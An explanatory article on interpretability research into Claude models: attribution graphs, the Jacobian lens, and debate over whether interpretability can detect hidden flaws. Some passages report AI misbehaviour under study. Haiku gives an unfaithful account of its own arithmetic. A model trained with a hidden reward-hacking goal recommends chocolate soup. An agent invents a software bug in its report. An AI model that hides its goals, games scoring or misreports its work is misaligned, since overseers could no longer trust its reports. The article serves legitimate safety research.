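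## A commercial language model explained in part: Claude 3.5 Haiku and later work

A dictionary of features doesn't show how one feature leads to another, or how they lead to an answer. In March 2025, Anthropic published an attempt to trace these connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model it had released the previous October. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents the study, and *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

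### How to build an attribution graph

An *attribution graph* is a diagram of the steps that lead from one prompt to one output token. Its nodes are mostly features, and its arrows show how much each feature contributes to others. One of the prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". Haiku might first identify the state as Texas and then retrieve its capital, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

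1. *Replace the MLPs with features.* Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a *transcoder* takes the activity that enters an MLP and uses features to predict what comes out, so it can stand in for the MLP. In the *cross-layer* version, a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. The predicted MLP output at layer 3, for example, is

   ŷ₃ = W₁₃a₁ + W₂₃a₂ + W₃₃a₃,

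   where a₁, a₂ and a₃ list how active the features of each layer are, and training sets the matrices. As with a sparse autoencoder, training penalises both errors and feature activity. The version for Haiku had 30 million features.

2. *Add what the features miss.* In a smaller, 18-layer model, the replacement chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts (the test left out tokens that the original found easy). For each prompt, the researchers therefore calculate the difference between what each MLP really produced and what the features predicted, and add it back as an *error node*. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine where each head looks, and hold them fixed. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same outputs as the original on that prompt.

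3. *Trace the influence.* With the attention patterns and a rescaling step held fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier nodes. If a "Texas" feature has an activity of 3 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a weight of 0.4, it contributes 1.2. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers remove the least influential parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by 20%. What remains often still has hundreds of nodes, which the researchers group by hand and label.

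4. *Intervene in the original model.* The graph describes the replacement, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers suppress or activate features in Haiku itself.

The exact match in the second step is weak evidence that the replacement is good, because the error nodes would make up for any replacement, however bad. If the features predicted nothing, the error nodes would supply everything. Nobody can interpret an error node, but its size shows how much the features leave out.

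In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also has direct arrows from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use a shortcut as well as the two-step route. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features in Haiku, the "Texas" features weakened and the model output other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, its output became "Sacramento".

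Some of these checks are less demanding than others. Lindsey and colleagues hold features at their altered values up to a chosen layer, and before that layer the direct effects match the graph automatically. The researchers therefore put most weight on changes in what the model writes, such as the switch to "Sacramento".

### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku correctly answers 95 when asked for 36 + 59. Lindsey and colleagues found two main parallel paths in the graph for this sum.

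| | Estimating the size | Finding the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| What the path uses | One number near 36, one near 60 | One number ending in 6, one ending in 9 |
| What it produces | A sum near 92 | A sum ending in 5 |

The model needs both paths to get the answer. The number ending in 5 that is closest to the estimate of 92 is 95, which is 3 away, while 85 is 7 away. Because numbers ending in 5 are 10 apart, the estimate can be off by almost 5 and the result will still be correct. The model gets the last digit from a memorised table of one-digit sums, as many people do.

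Haiku uses neither of the methods discussed earlier, storing every sum or adding columns and carrying. Someone choosing only between those two hypotheses would have been wrong, which is a reason to look inside the model before deciding what to test.

The researchers then asked Haiku how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the graph for the number 95 in this conversation contained the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add separately. Nothing in training required its explanation to match its computation. A model's account of how it reached an answer is therefore poor evidence of how it computed it, even when the account is fluent and the answer is right.

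The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. One was a list of references that cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, and the volume's year of publication, 1995, is 1959 + 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model predicted 1998 instead, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit. They don't know how the model detects that a reference calls for addition.

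### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Lindsey and colleagues also studied how Haiku writes a rhyming couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Since a language model produces one token at a time, they expected it to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

They found instead that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line had begun. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there made the model write a line that ended in "habit". The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features helped produce "like" by activating features that introduce a comparison.

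The researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended the next line with that word 70% of the time. After a first line about boxes of books, it wrote "Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit". A similar change at other positions in the original couplet had no effect.

This is good evidence that Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyme in advance, and one well-tested case is enough to show that such models can do so. It is much weaker evidence about how often they do. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, Haiku may have improvised, or the replacement model may have lacked the right features.

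### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimate that they gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, which they describe as a biased sample. Even in these cases, their graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does on the prompt.

One gap in the method is that it copies the model's attention patterns without explaining them. A graph can show that an attention head moved information from one word to another, but not why the head attended to the first. When the researchers asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the features for "opposite" seemed to work partly by changing where heads attend, and the graph couldn't show that step.

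The replacement may also get the right result through a different computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model whose real computation is known. The transcoder turned a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps, which matched the model's behaviour but hid how the model produced it. The usual penalty on feature activity can encourage this. If a "Dallas" feature can write directly to all later layers, it could promote "Austin" by itself, which would avoid the penalty for activating a "Texas" feature.

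In Haiku's case, the switch to "Sacramento" is strong evidence that the "Texas" step is real. The direct arrows from "Dallas" to "Austin" are harder to trust, because suppressing the "Dallas" features weakens both routes. The same paper reports preliminary evidence from real language models that cross-layer transcoders and ordinary single-layer ones sometimes lead to sharply different explanations of the same behaviour. This is another case of the identifiability problem, in a more elaborate method.

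None of these gaps is due to chance, because a graph explains the score a token gets before any random draw. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of the two papers, says that developers don't understand how models do most of what they do.

Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have since replicated and extended the method. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, presents their work.

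### Reading the unspoken steps of later Claude models

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of newer models in which they looked for something simpler than a graph. They argue that a small part of a model's activity represents words that the model is ready to use, even if it never writes them. They claim that the model depends on this part to reason through unspoken steps or report on something, but not for routine work such as continuing a sentence.

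To find these patterns, they measure how a small change in the residual stream at one layer affects the residual stream after the final layer, at the same position in the text or later. They average this effect over 1,000 texts:

Jₗ = average of ∂h(final)/∂h(l),

where h(l) is the activity at layer l. Multiplying a model's activity at that layer by Jₗ, rescaling the result and applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activity would, on average, make the model more likely to write. Averaging matters because an effect measured in one text might depend on something peculiar to that text. The researchers call this tool the *Jacobian lens*, and the set of patterns it picks out the *J-space*.

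One of their prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lens at the middle layers, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a similar hidden step, these swaps produced the answer that matched the new pattern 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5.

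Swapping the hidden step ("spider" for "ant") took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer ("8" for "6"). This is evidence against the objection that, because the lens finds patterns by their effect on the output, the first swap may just push the model towards the new answer. If it did, both swaps should work at the same depth in the network.

The researchers also built a pattern for each hidden step without using the lens, and split it into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The J-space part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the pattern's variation, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers stopped the change from spreading into the J-space at later layers.

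To separate reasoning from routine work, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the model's pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The model must therefore also represent the passage's language in a form that the swap didn't change.

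Suppressing the most active J-space patterns across many layers reduced accuracy on questions with a hidden step to almost zero. It hardly affected accuracy on multiple-choice tests or on judging whether a review was positive. The model got worse at translation and summarising but could still do both to some extent. In its summary for general readers, Anthropic makes the stronger claim that the model "lost its higher-order cognitive functions".

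### What outside scientists made of it

Anthropic invited several scientists to comment on the study and published their responses. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and colleagues mostly discuss the comparison with the brain. Dehaene and Naccache helped develop global workspace theory, which holds that people become conscious of information when their brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. The commentators call the study a landmark, but point out that the brain keeps such information active through feedback loops that are largely absent from the model. They also note that the lens shows about 25 active concepts at a time, while estimates of human working memory are usually three or four, though several of the 25 may belong to one idea.

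These doubts do not affect the swap experiments, because a pattern can control a model's answer whether or not it resembles anything in a brain. Dehaene and Naccache also mention that people often give fictitious accounts of their own mental processes, and they compare this to Haiku's account of addition.

Neel Nanda, who led the study of networks that add by rotation, now heads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind. In his part of the commentary, he finds the evidence for a kind of working memory persuasive. His group also tried to reproduce the results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba. Tests with several languages worked, but those on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the experiments or because the model is weaker.

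The test with two-step facts seemed to work at first, but swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the hidden step, so the test doesn't show that Qwen used the hidden step. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that the patterns for pairs such as "France" and "Paris" were too closely related. The replication matters because Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights, so outsiders can't repeat the original experiments.

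Nanda also distinguishes finding a model's variables from finding its algorithm, and thinks the lens mostly finds variables. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 correctly answers 49, and Gurnee and colleagues saw 21, 42 and 49 reach the top of the lens at successively later layers. This is good evidence that the model calculates in that order. But the lens doesn't show how the model gets from 4 and 17 to 21. It might estimate the size of the sum and look up the last digit, as Haiku did with 36 + 59, or do something else.

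Gurnee and colleagues list other limits. The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It lists concepts without showing how they relate to each other. The researchers can't make sense of some of its readings or tell in advance which tasks will depend on the J-space.

### How much detail is enough

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped that interpretability could reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He wanted something like an MRI scan for models, which could reveal problems such as a tendency to deceive people.

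In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post from December 2025, Nanda and his team said they had turned away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. They would instead choose practical problems and measure whether their methods helped. Nanda's expectations for the Jacobian lens are also modest. He thinks it will suggest useful hypotheses, but also miss important things and produce false alarms, and he wouldn't be surprised if it failed to help in a given investigation. He says hardly any existing technique does better.

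Others doubt that large networks have mechanisms short enough for people to understand. Earlier sections covered versions of this argument from Lillicrap and Kording, Wolfram and the AI Frontiers essay. The work on Haiku partly supports this view, since Lindsey and colleagues call "massive complexity" their most consistent finding and think only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe the model faithfully.

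However, the same work counts against the strongest version of the argument. One part of a large network can be described by a short rule, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5, and this description holds for sums, tables and journal references. A network can have many such parts even if nobody could ever write a short account of the whole. We can't tell how common they are from the prompts that gave no insight, because the tools may have failed even where a simple mechanism exists.

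How much detail is enough depends on what someone wants to do with the explanation.

A partial explanation can correct a false belief about a model, as the rhyme experiment did, or suggest a hypothesis worth checking. When Gurnee and colleagues gave a model fabricated search results, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "injection" that the model didn't necessarily write. Nanda says that when he first read the example, he wouldn't have thought of the hypothesis those words suggest. Such a hint is useful even if it is unreliable, because investigators can check it by other means.

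Partial understanding can also be enough to change a model, if someone measures the result. Gurnee and colleagues reasoned that if unspoken words guide a model's behaviour, then training it to talk about honesty when interrupted might make it more honest when nobody interrupts. They trained Haiku 4.5 this way and tested it on reports about work in which an AI agent had invented a software bug. The average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When they suppressed the patterns for 176 words related to ethics and reflection, it rose back to 0.22. They didn't need to know how the rest of the model works to see that the training had helped. Sharkey and colleagues' definition of understanding allows for this sort of practical goal.

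Explaining why a model did something is harder. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden goal of getting high scores from a flawed scoring system. One flaw was that the system favoured recipes with chocolate, and the model recommended chocolate as the best ingredient for soup. Suppressing the features for the hidden goal changed the answer to "vegetables", so the path from those features to "chocolate" was real. But it was fairly weak, and features for ordinary cooking had stronger paths to "chocolate". Someone who found only the first path would probably have overestimated its importance.

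A partial explanation is least useful for showing that a model has no dangerous tendency. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden flaw, and a method detects it in a quarter of those models, with no false alarms. If the method finds nothing in a model, the probability that the model has the flaw falls only from 10% to 7.7%. A method that detected 95% of such flaws would lower it to about 0.6%. Lindsey and colleagues similarly write that their own method would quite likely miss an important computation, and that finding no problem should reduce suspicion only very modestly.

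By this reasoning, Amodei's goal doesn't require a complete explanation of a model. A doctor can diagnose a broken arm from an X-ray without understanding the whole body. But the doctor also needs to know how often X-rays miss a fracture, and nobody knows how often interpretability methods miss hidden problems in language models.

One way to estimate it is to plant problems in models and count how many investigators find. Amodei's essay describes an exercise in which one team introduced a flaw and others searched for it. Planted problems may be unusually easy to find, though. Nanda suspects that such training keeps the planted topic active in a model all the time, and in the model that recommended chocolate soup, features for the flawed scoring system were active in every conversation, whatever the subject. A tool could therefore detect most planted problems and still miss one that arose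 in ordinary training.
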